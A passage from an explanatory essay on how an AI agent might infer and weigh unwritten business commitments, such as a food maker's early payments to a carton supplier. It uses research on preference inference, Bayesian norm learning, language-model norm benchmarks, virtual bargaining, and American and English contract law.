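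Favors that run both ways are better evidence, since each side seems to be getting something. *Relational Adaptation Under Reel Authority* (Barron et al., 2020) examines revenue-sharing contracts between film distributors and an exhibitor that had discretion over whether and when to show each film. The two sides often renegotiated the contract after a film had finished its run, which is consistent with distributors rewarding the exhibitor for decisions that had helped both. But two favors can also have separate causes. The food maker might pay early in January because of its year-end, and the supplier might waive a charge in March because its presses are idle.

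Neither favor has stopped in eight years, so we cannot observe whether one would stop if the other did. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, a review of field studies by economists, look instead for temptations that people resisted.

Kenyan growers can sell roses through an auction in the Netherlands or directly to foreign buyers at an agreed price. Let p be that price, pₐ the auction price and q the quantity. A grower who breaks the deal and sells at the auction gains (pₐ − p) × q. A buyer who keeps the roses and refuses to pay gains p × q. If neither cheats, the future of the relationship must be worth at least the sum of these gains, pₐ × q, to the pair. For most pairs, this sum is largest in the week of Valentine's Day, when auction prices are about 40% higher than in an average week. Macchiavello and Morjaria estimate that the average relationship is worth 384%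 of its weekly turnover.

An agent could apply the same reasoning to the waivers. A supplier gives up very little by waiving a rush charge in a slack month, but if it does so when every carton maker in the district is turning work away, it gives up real money and probably expects something in return. The method works for roses because the auction puts a price on what each side gives up. Nobody auctions time on a carton press, so the agent would have to guess the value of a waiver from things like quoted delivery times.

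The counterparty's surprise is the most direct evidence. If the supplier's finance director writes in January that she was expecting the money by the 10th, that suggests somebody was counting on it. She might also write this if she had misread the contract, or if she wanted faster payment and thought a new contact might agree to it. The message also comes only after the first late payment, and some suppliers will never send one. Still, an agent that replies by quoting the 30-day clause, as it would to a routine payment query, wastes some of the best evidence it is likely to get.

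### The vase that nobody broke

AI researchers have a general version of this inference. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) applies it to the problem of the robot and the vase. The paper infers the missing instruction from the state of the room, rather than from a community's norms as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did. People have been walking through the room for some time and the vase is intact. Careless people would probably have broken it by now, so whoever lives there seems to care about it.

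Their algorithm, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, makes that argument in steps. Alice is the person who was there before the robot.

1. Guess how much Alice cares about each feature of the room, such as broken vases, carpets and doors. The guess is a list of weights, θ.
2. Predict how someone with those weights would act. The model assumes that Alice nearly always picks the best action when it is much better than the others, and acts almost at random when there is little between them.
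3. Take every sequence of T steps that could have ended with the room as the robot found it, s₀, and add up the probabilities: p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ).
4. Adjust the weights in whichever direction makes s₀ more probable, and repeat from step 2 until no adjustment helps.
5. Combine the resulting weights with the robot's stated goal. It still heads for the door, but breaking a vase now counts against it.

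A simplified version works on the carton payments. If the old buyer didn't care when he paid, and each winter's payment was as likely to be early as not, the chance of eight early payments in a row would be 1 in 256. If he meant to pay early and managed it 19 years in 20, the chance would be 0.95⁸, or 66%. The payments are about 170 times as likely if he meant to pay early as if he didn't care. But he would have paid early just as often if he were only being tidy, so we can't tell from the payments whether he was keeping a promise.

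Shah and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they tested the algorithm in small simulated grid worlds. In one, a toy train needed batteries, one battery was gone, and the train was running. The algorithm inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the two preferences would leave nearly the same scene. It still behaved correctly and delivered the next battery.

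Another of their worlds shows why an agent shouldn't simply preserve whatever it finds. They compared the algorithm with a robot that was penalized for any change to its surroundings. That robot immediately broke a moving toy train, because a broken train stays where it is. An agent that continued every regular practice in the food maker's accounts would make a milder version of the same mistake. It would keep forgotten subscriptions and outdated delivery slots along with the early payments.

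The algorithm also depends on assumptions that Shah and colleagues call unrealistic. It assumes that the robot knows how its world works, which the robot needs to distinguish what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. It also assumes that programmers have listed the features that might matter. For the cartons, the agent would have to know how suppliers usually bill, and programmers would have to list "the supplier's cash position" before anyone suspected that it was relevant.

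### Why old practices show up and new promises don't

The robot must also assume how long Alice has been acting, T. A longer history makes it easier to learn what to avoid but can make it harder to learn what to do. The longer the vase has survived, the stronger the evidence that somebody was protecting it. Similarly, eight years without a rush charge is good evidence that the supplier was choosing not to charge one. But if Alice has picked only two apples in 100 steps, she can't have wanted apples much. In the same way, a favor that the food maker did twice in eight years looks like something it hardly cared about, even if the supplier needed it only twice.

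In one test, the vase stood well away from Alice's route, so finding it unbroken was no evidence that she wanted it intact. The robot's own route ran straight through the vase, and the robot knocked it over. The same problem arises with a promise that hasn't yet fallen due. If the former buyer told the supplier in his last spring on the job that it could match any rival's bid at the next renewal, that promise hasn't yet changed any payment or order. The robot did better when it was unsure where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have met the vase, and so it left the vase alone. An agent can likewise consider situations that never came up, but it will need to ask a person what would have happened in them.

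Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as another kind of choice, made from all the states people could have left it in, so it can be combined with explicit feedback such as reward and punishment in one calculation. A business agent could then use both a payment pattern and an angry email as evidence for the same conclusion. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the full list of possible pasts with a learned model that works backward from the present. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the method learned to balance fairly well. It needed 50 snapshots to match a leap closely, probably because one frame of an animal in mid-air doesn't show how it got there. The simulation went back at most ten steps because errors in the learned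 model accumulate.

Lindner and colleagues add two cautions that apply to any firm's records. First, a messy room doesn't mean its owner likes mess, because he may have been too busy to clean. Second, the method assumes that one person shaped the environment, but real environments are shaped by many people who constrain one another. An invoice paid on day nine might reflect the buyer's goodwill, the treasurer's indifference or the supplier's daily phone calls.

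Systems built on language models have general knowledge that programmers once had to supply by hand. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026), a household robot uses camera images of a real home to decide whether to clean, wait or return to its dock. But general knowledge can't cover all the habits of a particular household. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a vague instruction and records of three earlier episodes. GPT-5.5 identified the person's unstated preference 85% of the time, against 50% without the records. The researchers had picked out the relevant episodes, though, and they acknowledge that a deployed agent would have to retrieve them from memory itself. The carton agent would have to find the January invoices among thousands, with no hint that they matter.

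### Asking people, and recording them

A departing buyer knows things about a supplier that the ledger can't contain. To learn them, the agent could ask about a specific pattern in the records, such as "You paid them within nine days every January. What would have happened if you'd taken 30?" The records can't answer this because he never broke the pattern. The usual handover question, "Is there anything I should know about this supplier?", works poorly because it asks him to list things he stopped noticing years ago. The agent should also ask what he has promised for the future, because nothing in the records will prompt that question.

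The buyer may misremember, or exaggerate how much depended on him. He may also have something to hide, like the dismissed loan officers at BancoEstado who had been renewing bad loans. Interviews lasting half an hour for each of 300 suppliers would also take 150 hours, and the buyer has a limited number of weeks left.

The supplier knows whether it was relying on the money, which the food maker can only guess. But the supplier gains from saying yes, and asking reveals that the food maker no longer remembers the arrangement. The two accounts are most useful together, because comparing them can expose the kind of hidden disagreement that Macaulay described.

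The agent can search messages and recorded meetings without taking up anyone's time. If the buyer and the supplier had made their deal on a recorded call, the agent could find it in seconds. Firms that record more will lose fewer spoken promises, and if they record every call and meeting, the problem may mostly disappear.

But people don't say aloud what the listener already knows. Xu and colleagues give this as the reason instructions are always incomplete, and it applies even more to old business partners. By the eighth winter, the buyer and the supplier may not have mentioned the payments for years. When they do, they may use shorthand like that of Weber and Camerer's students, who came to describe a whole photograph with the word "PowerPoint". Only someone who already knows about the arrangement would recognize it in a transcript that reads "usual thing in January?" and "of course". The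 conversation that started the arrangement probably took place before anyone was recording.

Some people will also avoid being recorded. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties sometimes leave out terms they could have written down, because the gap gives them a way to respond to conduct that no contract can cover. People who want to keep a term vague can discuss it over lunch, where they aren't recorded. A supplier is also less likely to admit that it can't make payroll if it knows the customer is keeping a transcript, and in the carton example the understanding may have begun with that admission.

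The law also limits recording. California generally requires everyone on a confidential call to consent before anyone records it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires. An archive of every conversation, held for decades in case one of them contains a promise, would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Constant recording will probably preserve a record of many explicit promises made from now on, but it will help much less with understandings that grew out of conduct.

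### What false alarms do to the people who answer them

Suppose the agent reviews 1,000 regular practices in the food maker's accounts and 5% of them, or 50, are commitments. It flags 90% of the commitments, which is 45, and 10% of the 950 habits, which is 95. Of its 140 flags, only 45 are right, or 32%. In general, if b is the share of practices that are commitments, h the share of commitments that the agent flags and f the share of habits that it flags by mistake, then

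share of flags that are right = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f).

With the same detector, the result depends heavily on b.

| Practices that are commitments | Correct flags per 1,000 practices | False flags per 1,000 practices | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |

The 5% figure is invented. A firm could roughly estimate its own by picking a few dozen practices at random and asking the people who know them best.

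Someone then has to answer the 140 questions. At 15 minutes each, that takes 35 hours, nearly 24 of them spent on habits. The bigger problem is that so many questions make the answers less reliable. A purchasing manager who finds no commitment behind the first dozen will be tempted to answer "just a habit" to the rest without looking. If she does that for a third of the 45 real commitments the detector caught, the firm recognizes only 30 of the 50, so the share caught falls from 90% to 60%. Asking about the 15 she dismissed arguably did more harm than good, because the file now shows that a person checked them.

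Software that looks for breaches of best practice in event logs also raises false alarms. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) reports a substantial number from its detector, but treats them as acceptable when the aim is to miss as few violations as possible, because users can easily filter out the kinds of rule that cause them. Filtering by kind is riskier with business relationships. Early payment may be a habit with 19 suppliers and a promise to the twentieth, so a manager who turns off all questions about early payment will also miss the one about that promise.

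Waiting for two signs before asking would help. If an early-payment pattern and an unused right each appeared in 90% of commitments and 10% of habits, independently of each other, the agent would flag about 40 commitments and 10 habits, and 81% of its flags would be right. It would also miss about ten commitments instead of five. In practice the signs won't be fully independent. For example, an out-of-date contract on file could make the payments look early and the rush charges look waived.

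### Commitments that leave no trace

Even a detector that raised no false alarms would miss some commitments. A supplier may have promised to serve the food maker first in a shortage, but if there has been no shortage, the promise has had no effect to detect. A buyer may have agreed never to approach the supplier's main rival, but the accounts would look the same if the buyer had no interest in the rival.

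Suppose that in his last month the old buyer told the supplier's owner in a car park that if her press ever broke down, the food maker would wait two weeks before buying cartons elsewhere. She relied on this and let her breakdown insurance lapse, but the lapsed policy is in her files, not the food maker's. The promise has not changed any of the food maker's payments or orders, so the food maker's records are the same as if the conversation had never happened. An agent that has only those records cannot find the promise, however well it reasons. If nobody asked the buyer about it before he left, the agent will learn of it only when the press breaks down and the owner brings it up.

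## Working out what the commitment requires

An agent that finds eight early payments made in winter still can't tell what to do next January. The food maker may have committed to paying its supplier within nine days, before Christmas, or whenever the supplier runs short of cash, or it may have made no commitment about timing. The records hold only dates and amounts, so the agent has to infer the rule behind the payments.

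### Three explanations for eight early winters

The standard tool for this is Bayesian inference. It starts with a list of possible explanations and gives each one a prior, which is how likely it seemed before anyone looked at the evidence. Each explanation also implies some chance of producing the evidence. Multiply the two numbers for each explanation, divide by the total so that the results add up to 1, and the outcome is the explanation's posterior, or how likely it is now:

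P(explanation | evidence) = P(explanation) × P(evidence | explanation) / the sum of that product over all the explanations.

Suppose the agent considers three explanations for the carton payments. The old buyer may have been keeping a commitment (prior probability 0.2). He may have paid whenever it suited him, which happened to be early (0.6). Or he may have paid early because he had to spend his budget before March (0.2). A buyer with a commitment would pay early in 95% of winters, allowing for the occasional slip, and so would a buyer with a budget to use up. A buyer who paid when it suited him would pay early in half of winters.

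After eight early winters, the three products are 0.2 × 0.95⁸ = 0.133, 0.6 × 0.5⁸ = 0.002, and 0.133 again. Dividing each by their total gives about 0.50, 0.01 and 0.50. The table shows how the agent would reach these values and what happens to them if it keeps watching.

| Early winters in a row | Commitment | Convenience | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 28% | 44% | 28% |
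| 3 | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| 8 | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | under 0.01% | 50% |

Convenience quickly becomes unlikely, but early payments don't help the agent decide between a commitment and a budget, which is the choice that matters. Each winter with an early payment multiplies the products for both by 0.95, so the ratio between them stays where the priors set it. An agent that began by thinking a commitment three times as likely as a budget would still think so after a century of early payments.

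To break the tie, the agent needs a case where the two explanations predict different things. Suppose the food maker froze its budgets one winter, and a buyer without spare budget would pay early only 20% of the time. If he paid early anyway, that ninth winter would raise the probability of a commitment from 50% to 82%. The agent could also check the other suppliers on the same budget, since a buyer with money to use up would probably have paid them early too. Or it could ask him a question whose answer would depend on which explanation is true.

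The result also depends on which reasons the agent lists. An agent that never thought of the budget would be 98% sure that the buyer was keeping a commitment, and it could not detect the omission from the arithmetic. A fuller list would also include the possibility that the buyer had both reasons, perhaps because he promised early payment knowing he would have money to use up.

### Learning rules by watching an orchard

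In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) applied the same reasoning to 68 candidate rules in a simulated orchard. Agents earn a point for each apple they eat, and the apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five rules. One forbids taking apples from someone else's land, and another requires an agent in the role of cleaner to clean the river once it is more than 30% dirty. A newcomer can watch everything the others do, but nobody tells it the rules.

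It learns them as follows.

1. Start with the full list of 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, and give each a prior of 5%.
2. For each rule, work out how the others would act if they all knew that rule and it were the only one. The model assumes that an agent picks an action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is what the agent expects to gain from the action, less a penalty if the action breaks the rule.
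3. Watch what the others do, and raise the belief in each rule that made those actions more likely.
4. Follow any rule whose probability reaches 95%.

A simple case shows why this works. An agent can take an apple on a neighbor's land, worth 1 point, or walk past it, worth 0. With no rule against it, the agent takes the apple with probability e / (e + 1), or 73%, and walks past 27% of the time. If there is a rule, and breaking it loses 1 point, both choices are worth 0 and the agent walks past half the time, so walking past is about 1.9 times as likely if the rule exists. One such walk is weak evidence, but ten in a row raise the probability of the rule from 5% to 96%. The newcomer learns nothing about the rule when an agent walks past bare ground, because the agent had no apple to give up.

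The newcomer learned most of the five rules within 300 steps of the simulation, whereas earlier methods that learned by trial and error had needed millions. On average it found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it inferred were real, or roughly four out of 13.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan examined the errors, which an agent reading supplier accounts could easily make too. One rule obliged the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, but the farmer had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to do so and often failed. The newcomer's belief in that rule averaged only 40%, because the newcomer mistook a duty that was hard to keep for no duty at all. A buyer who always meant to pay early, but whose accounts department kept losing the invoice, would leave the same impression.

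The newcomer also came to believe that nobody was allowed to move while the river was more than 55% dirty. Nobody had moved at that level of pollution, but only because the cleaner almost always kept the river below it.

A third error arose because the newcomer judged each rule as if the others didn't exist, since considering every combination of 68 rules would take far too long. It could then believe in several overlapping rules when one would have accounted for everything it saw. Statisticians call the missing step "explaining away". In the case of the carton payments, the commitment comes out at 98% when judged on its own against convenience, and so does the budget. An agent using the shortcut would treat both as established, even though the payments give it reason to believe in only one of them and don't show which.

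The method also relies on everyone following the same rules, so that a newcomer can combine what it learns from all of them. In another experiment, old agents died and novices replaced them. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because a novice had five others to watch. Duties attached to a role faded even when agents lived for 600 steps. This was partly a technical problem, since agents sometimes dropped a duty halfway through. But a novice in a given role also had only one predecessor to learn from, much like whoever takes over from the carton buyer.

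### Language models given the same kind of evidence

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer was a purpose-built program. Two studies from late 2026 put language models in its place.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places the model in a simulated café, shop or post office where everyone follows a hidden, deliberately arbitrary rule, such as queuing in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red X visible to everyone. The model has 200 steps to work out the rule while running its own errands. After that, it can learn nothing further and has to complete new errands without breaking the rule.

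Claude Opus 5 did best of the models, finishing its errands with no violations 55.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0%, but 90.7% when Li and colleagues told it the rule, so it failed mostly because it didn't find the rule and much less because it didn't follow it. People reached 88.0%, though that figure is inflated because it uses the best performance on each rule. Newer models will probably score higher.

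For the carton case, how the models learned is more worrying than their scores. They improved most after breaking the rule themselves, less after seeing someone else get a red X, and hardly at all from watching others behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol once decided that it must keep its distance from members of another group. It then watched other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without any penalty, but it kept believing in the rule until it got a red X itself. Penalties in this world are automatic, so a single unpunished move should have been enough to show that the rule was wrong. A supplier's records consist almost entirely of correct behavior, the evidence that these models used least, and to learn from its own violation, the agent would have to pay the supplier late.

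In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to business life, because their models got no explanation when they broke a rule. A model joins a group that discusses difficult exam questions. The group shares its reasoning only with members who follow a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Anyone else gets the reply "No response." Models that only remembered their past discussions largely failed to learn the rule. They did better with an added component used only to look for one.

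Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members of the group quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and the newcomers that followed the real rule best copied the quirks most. One model's written description of the rule listed the required symbol and three irrelevant habits. Making the quirks a burden didn't help. When answers had a 200-word limit and one of the quirks was to open with a sonnet, most newcomers got worse at both the rule and the exam questions. Children, by contrast, copy less when copying is a burden.

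Li and colleagues got a milder result on the same point. They gave the crowd an irrelevant habit for the eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered, and the model never mistook the habit for the rule. But those were its eight best rules, and a red X marks the exact move that caused the offense. A supplier who has gone quiet is more like "No response", which leaves the newcomer to guess which move it was.

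Suppose the old carton buyer rang the supplier's owner before each early payment, always paid on a Tuesday and sent a hamper at Christmas. The owner may need only the early payment. Or the phone call might have reassured her, because it let her tell the bank that the money was coming. An agent that copies everything the buyer did will keep the commitment by accident for as long as it can afford to, but when someone asks it to cut costs, it won't know which part to keep.

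### Two bonus rules that agreed until the third year

The same tie between commitment and budget appears in a real case, the pay dispute at Credit Suisse First Boston, so it isn't just a product of invented numbers. Going by Gibbons and Henderson's account, this is what the bankers' rule, "match the market", and their Swiss owners' rule, "pay for performance", called for each year.

| | Rival banks | First Boston | "Match the market" | "Pay for performance" |
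|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | Did poorly | Did poorly | Low bonuses | Low bonuses |
| Year 3 | Did well | Better than before, worse than rivals | High bonuses | Middling bonuses |

Each side said its rule was normal in its own industry. In Bayesian terms, they started with different priors, and two years of low bonuses changed neither.

Credit Suisse paid more in the third year than in either of the first two. It was keeping its word by its own rule but breaking it by the bankers' rule. Gibbons and Henderson point out that an action one party intends as cooperation can look like betrayal to the other.

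Even then, the bankers couldn't be sure what they had learned. Gibbons and Henderson suggest the Swiss may instead have mainly wanted a global financial supermarket, and could do without a top investment bank once it became expensive. The bonuses would have been middling whether the cause was a sincere misunderstanding or a change of heart.

The difficulty at Lincoln Electric went deeper. The yearly bonus there was about as large as everything a worker earned from piece rates, and the bonus pool took about half of the company's profit before tax and bonuses. Gibbons writes a worker's pay as

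w = s + b × p + B(y),

where s is a salary, b is the rate paid on measured output p, and B is a bonus for the worker's whole contribution y, including things like dependability that nobody can measure well. A court can enforce the first two terms, but the third is at the firm's discretion.

Decades of bonuses at Lincoln gave everyone plenty of evidence about B, but none about whose profits should count once the overseas plants lost money. That question had never come up, so there may have been no answer in anyone's head. At First Boston, by contrast, each side had a rule in mind, and a sufficiently suspicious observer could have written both down. Gibbons and Henderson describe a model by Ellison and Holden in which a boss and a worker cannot discuss some situations until they have experienced them together, so what they come to understand depends partly on which situations happen to come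 first.

The same may be true of the cartons. The retired buyer might have a firm view on whether the food maker would still owe early payment in a winter when the supplier had plenty of cash, or he might equally say that he had never thought about it.

### Penalties that nobody has seen

The agent also needs some idea of what the supplier would do if the food maker paid late, and its records are even less help here. A buyer who keeps a commitment 95% of the time has a 34% chance of breaking it at least once in eight winters, but the food maker never did, so the records don't show how the supplier reacts to a late payment. That reaction would have been the most useful entry in the file.

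So the agent has to guess the penalty. The supplier might charge £5,000 for the next rush order and do nothing more. She might charge for all six rush orders each year, move the food maker to the back of the queue, or quietly find another customer for the time on her press. Eight trouble-free years are equally consistent with all of these, so the agent's estimate of the penalty is again only its prior.

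An agent that knew the rule would not know the penalty either. At Toyota, any worker can pull a cord that calls a supervisor and may stop the assembly line. Gibbons and Henderson write that workers who thought management was abusing the arrangement might pull the cord constantly, sabotage the line or stay at home. Nobody could work out those responses from the instruction to pull the cord when something is wrong. NormGym avoids the problem by putting at least one rule-breaker in every scene, so that the newcomer can see a penalty.

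The early years of a relationship are a better place to look. Gibbons and Henderson describe a model by Chassang in which an investor works with a partner whose methods are still unproven. At first the investor has to punish every failure, because the investor can't tell bad luck from slacking. Once a method has succeeded, the investor can overlook a later failure. On this view, penalties cluster at the start and then disappear. In the carton case, an invoice for a rush order from before the eight good years might show what the supplier does when customers pay on day 30.

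People also pass on stories about what happened to someone who broke an understanding, and Gibbons and Henderson think this may be how long-standing partners remind each other of what is at stake. An agent could ask the sales staff or the drivers whether this supplier has ever fallen out with a customer. The stories may have been exaggerated over time, but they would still be better evidence than eight winters without trouble.

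### Asking what the two sides would have agreed

Another approach is to ask what the parties would have agreed if they had discussed it, rather than reconstruct the rule from behavior. Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues (2014), in *Unwritten rules*, call this virtual bargaining. They propose that people coordinate by imagining the deal they would reach if they talked and then acting on it, provided the deal is obvious to both and each knows it is obvious to the other. Two people moving a table, for example, rarely discuss who takes which end, but they start talking if the answer isn't obvious.

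Strangers can be remarkably good at this. *How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023) describes experiments in which one player knows what is under three boxes and can help a partner only by placing a single token. If there is one banana and two scorpions, players put the token on the banana. If both players know that there are two bananas and one scorpion, they switch at once and mark the scorpion, because the partner can then safely open the other two boxes. They do this without discussion and with a new partner every round. When the partner doesn't know how many bananas there are, players switch much less often, because the simulated deal has to rest on facts that both sides know they share.

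Misyak and colleagues score possible deals with a formula from the mathematician John Nash, as do Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. The formula multiplies together what each party would gain compared with having no deal, and selects the deal with the largest product.

For the cartons, let n be the number of rush charges that the supplier waives each year, and let V be what early payment is worth to her in a year, in thousands of pounds. Compared with paying on day 30 and paying for every rush order, the food maker gains 5n − 4 and the supplier gains V − 5n. The agent looks for the n that makes

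(5n − 4) × (V − 5n)

as large as possible. If early payment is worth £56,000 to the supplier, perhaps because her factory would otherwise close for part of January, the answer is six waived charges, and each side gains £26,000. That is the arrangement they actually have. If it is worth only £36,000, the answer is four. The method gives a sensible result either way, but V is in the supplier's books, and the agent can't see them.

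Levine and colleagues argue that an AI system should decide case by case whether to look up a rule, simulate a negotiation, or hold a real one. Each method takes more effort than the one before, and the system should pick whichever has the best expected result after accounting for that effort. They tested this on 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a research partner whom it can't reach. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models told to follow rules often got those wrong, while models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose a method for each case were also highly accurate, and the length of their answers fell between those of the other two groups.

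But Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and the correct answers themselves, and for the hard cases they treated the answer a simulated negotiation would reach as correct. The near-perfect score therefore shows that models can reason this way when asked. It doesn't show whether the owner of the file would really have agreed.

The bigger difficulty is that real understandings are often local and arbitrary. Early payment in exchange for free rush orders is a good deal for both sides, but so is early payment in exchange for a lower carton price, free storage, or first place in the queue during a shortage. An agent that simulates the bargaining can work out that all of these are reasonable, but not which one the buyer and the supplier settled on, just as it couldn't have predicted the nicknames that Weber and Camerer's students invented for their photographs. The banana experiments don't test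 this, because in each version one answer is plainly better than the rest.

Misyak and colleagues do accept that past dealings matter. If a singer and a support band split the money evenly at their last gig, both will expect an even split at the next one, and either would be outraged if the other demanded more. A precedent can break a tie between deals that are otherwise equally good, but only if both sides remember it and know that they both do. They write that if one partner is known to have lost their memory, the other is unlikely to rely on the precedent. A supplier who learns that software now handles the payments may wonder whether she is dealing with such a partner.

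Two honest simulations may also fail to match. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* lists the usual causes, including self-serving bias and the difficulty of forgetting what one knows and the other side doesn't. If the two sides at Credit Suisse First Boston had each asked what they would have agreed about bonuses, the bankers would probably have answered "match the market" and the Swiss "pay for performance". *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* goes further, arguing that the result of an imaginary negotiation gives neither player grounds to expect the other to act on it.

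Virtual bargaining is more useful for questions that the parties never settled. The record, or someone who remembers, has to establish that this supplier waives rush charges and this food maker pays early, because those terms are arbitrary. Virtual bargaining can then help with a winter when the supplier has plenty of cash. The two would probably have agreed that the food maker could take its 30 days that year, as long as it told her in advance. This is still a guess, but it doesn't override anything they had worked out themselves.

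### What a language model adds

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had to write out their candidate rules in advance, and they suggest that language models could supply the priors instead, which looks like a good use for them. A model trained on general text has learned that departments rush to spend budgets before the year ends, that small manufacturers run short of cash in the winter, and that businesspeople trade favors. It could add the budget to the list of candidates without anyone mentioning it, and so avoid assigning 98% probability to the wrong one. It can also estimate how often each type of buyer would pay early, and can mostly follow the rule once someone states it.

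But when the evidence fits both explanations equally well, the model's estimate is just its prior. Suppose it has learned from its reading that commitments explain this kind of pattern three times as often as leftover budgets. It will give the carton commitment a probability of about 75%, and it will give the same estimate for every other supplier with eight early winters. That may be a fair estimate for suppliers in general, but it contains no information specific to this one.

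It may help to have the language model propose the explanations and an ordinary program update their probabilities. A program would have counted the 173 moves that GPT-5.6 Sol ignored. It would also show when two explanations are tied. A language model asked about the carton payments may well write a fluent paragraph in favor of whichever explanation it generated first. The program would return 50% for a commitment and 50% for a budget, and show that another winter of the same kind won't change either number.

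## Deciding whether the commitment binds the organization

Suppose the retired carton buyer answers the phone and tells the agent that he paid early because the supplier needed the money, not to use up a budget, and that she waived the rush charges because he paid early. The agent now knows that an understanding existed, but not whether the food maker has to keep it. A court might enforce it. Even if no court would, the food maker might still owe the supplier something in honor, and it could lose the free rush orders by breaking the understanding. Some understandings don't bind even in honor, because they are illegal, have lapsed, or were made by someone who had no authority to make them.

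The legal answer varies by country. An English court would probably hear a dispute over these cartons, but American law gives past conduct more weight, so its effect is easier to see there.

### How American courts use past conduct

Section 1-303 of New York's Uniform Commercial Code, *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (New York State Senate, 2014), lets courts use these three kinds of conduct to interpret an agreement and to supplement or qualify its terms.

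| Kind of conduct | Definition | In the carton example |
|---|---|---|
| Course of performance | Repeated conduct under one agreement, which the other side knows about, could object to and accepts | Eight winters of early payment under the present contract |
| Course of dealing | Conduct in earlier transactions that gives the two parties a common basis for understanding each other | Early payment under a previous carton contract |
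| Usage of trade | A practice so regular in a place or trade that people can justifiably expect it | Every carton maker in the district waives rush charges for regular customers |

A court tries to read the conduct and the written terms as consistent. If it can't reasonably do so, the written terms take priority, followed by course of performance, course of dealing and usage of trade.

The early payments don't help the supplier much because they are consistent with the contract. A buyer with 30 days to pay may pay on day nine, so doing it eight times doesn't show that the food maker gave up its right to the other 21 days. The supplier's failure to object proves little, since hardly anyone objects to early payment. The supplier did, however, have a right to a £5,000 rush charge each time, and 48 times she didn't ask for it. Section 1-303 lets a court treat such conduct as evidence that she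 waived the term. American law would therefore do more to protect the food maker's free rush orders than the supplier's early payments.

Even so, under section 2-209 of the Code, a party that has waived a term can restore it for the future by giving reasonable notice, unless the other side has relied on the waiver so much that restoring the term would be unjust. If the food maker stopped paying early, the supplier could announce that rush orders will cost £5,000 from March, and the food maker would probably have to pay.

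### Whole-agreement clauses and reliance

Many contracts include a clause that makes the document the whole agreement. The High Court (2019) quoted a typical one in *Bates v Post Office (No 3)*, from a grant agreement between the Post Office and a federation of the people who run its branches. Under that clause, no agreement left out of the document, oral or otherwise, "shall be of any force or effect".

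In America, an agent would usually be wrong to treat this clause in the carton contract as permission to ignore anything unwritten. Section 2-202 of the Code allows courts to use conduct and custom to explain or supplement even a final written agreement. Under the official comment, the parties are assumed to have taken conduct and custom for granted unless they "carefully negated" them. The clause also covers only what the parties had agreed when they signed, so it doesn't settle what they agreed later.

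Some contracts require later changes to be in writing. The UK Supreme Court enforced such a clause in *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018). A firm that was behind on payments for its London offices claimed that the operator's credit controller had agreed to a new schedule over the phone. The judges held that the clause made any such agreement ineffective. They said that someone who had relied on an informal change might still be protected, but would need to point to more than the informal promise itself.

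Reliance counts for more in the United States. Under section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a court can enforce a promise that was never part of a bargain if the person who made it should have expected the other to rely on it, the other did rely on it, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. If the supplier turned down a winter loan because the buyer had promised to pay early, she could argue that the promise should be enforced.

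### Why Marks and Spencer could end a 30-year relationship

English judges add an unwritten term to a contract only if it is necessary. Under the test that the UK Supreme Court set out in 2015, which the High Court quoted in *Bates*, a reasonable reader must consider the term either so obvious that it goes without saying or necessary for the contract to work as a business deal. The reader must judge this as of the day the parties made the contract. This is a serious obstacle for an understanding that developed over eight winters, because nobody had paid early by that day.

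The supplier could argue instead that the conduct created a separate contract. The Court of Appeal's decision in *Baird Textile Holdings Ltd v Marks & Spencer Plc* (2001) is the leading example of how hard this is to prove. Baird had supplied clothes to Marks and Spencer for 30 years and was one of its four main suppliers. By 1998 it was selling the retailer £205.5 million of clothing a year, which was 30% to 40% of its turnover. It had appointed managers whom Marks and Spencer chose. The retailer's former chairman testified that the understanding was "once a major supplier to M&S, always a supplier", unless the supplier performed poorly. In October 1999 Marks and Spencer announced, without warning, that it would stop buying from Baird at the end of the season. Baird argued that it should have had three years' notice, and claimed £53.6 million.

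Marks and Spencer asked for judgment without a trial. The judges accepted that Baird had a real prospect of proving what it alleged about the relationship, but decided that it would lose even if it did.

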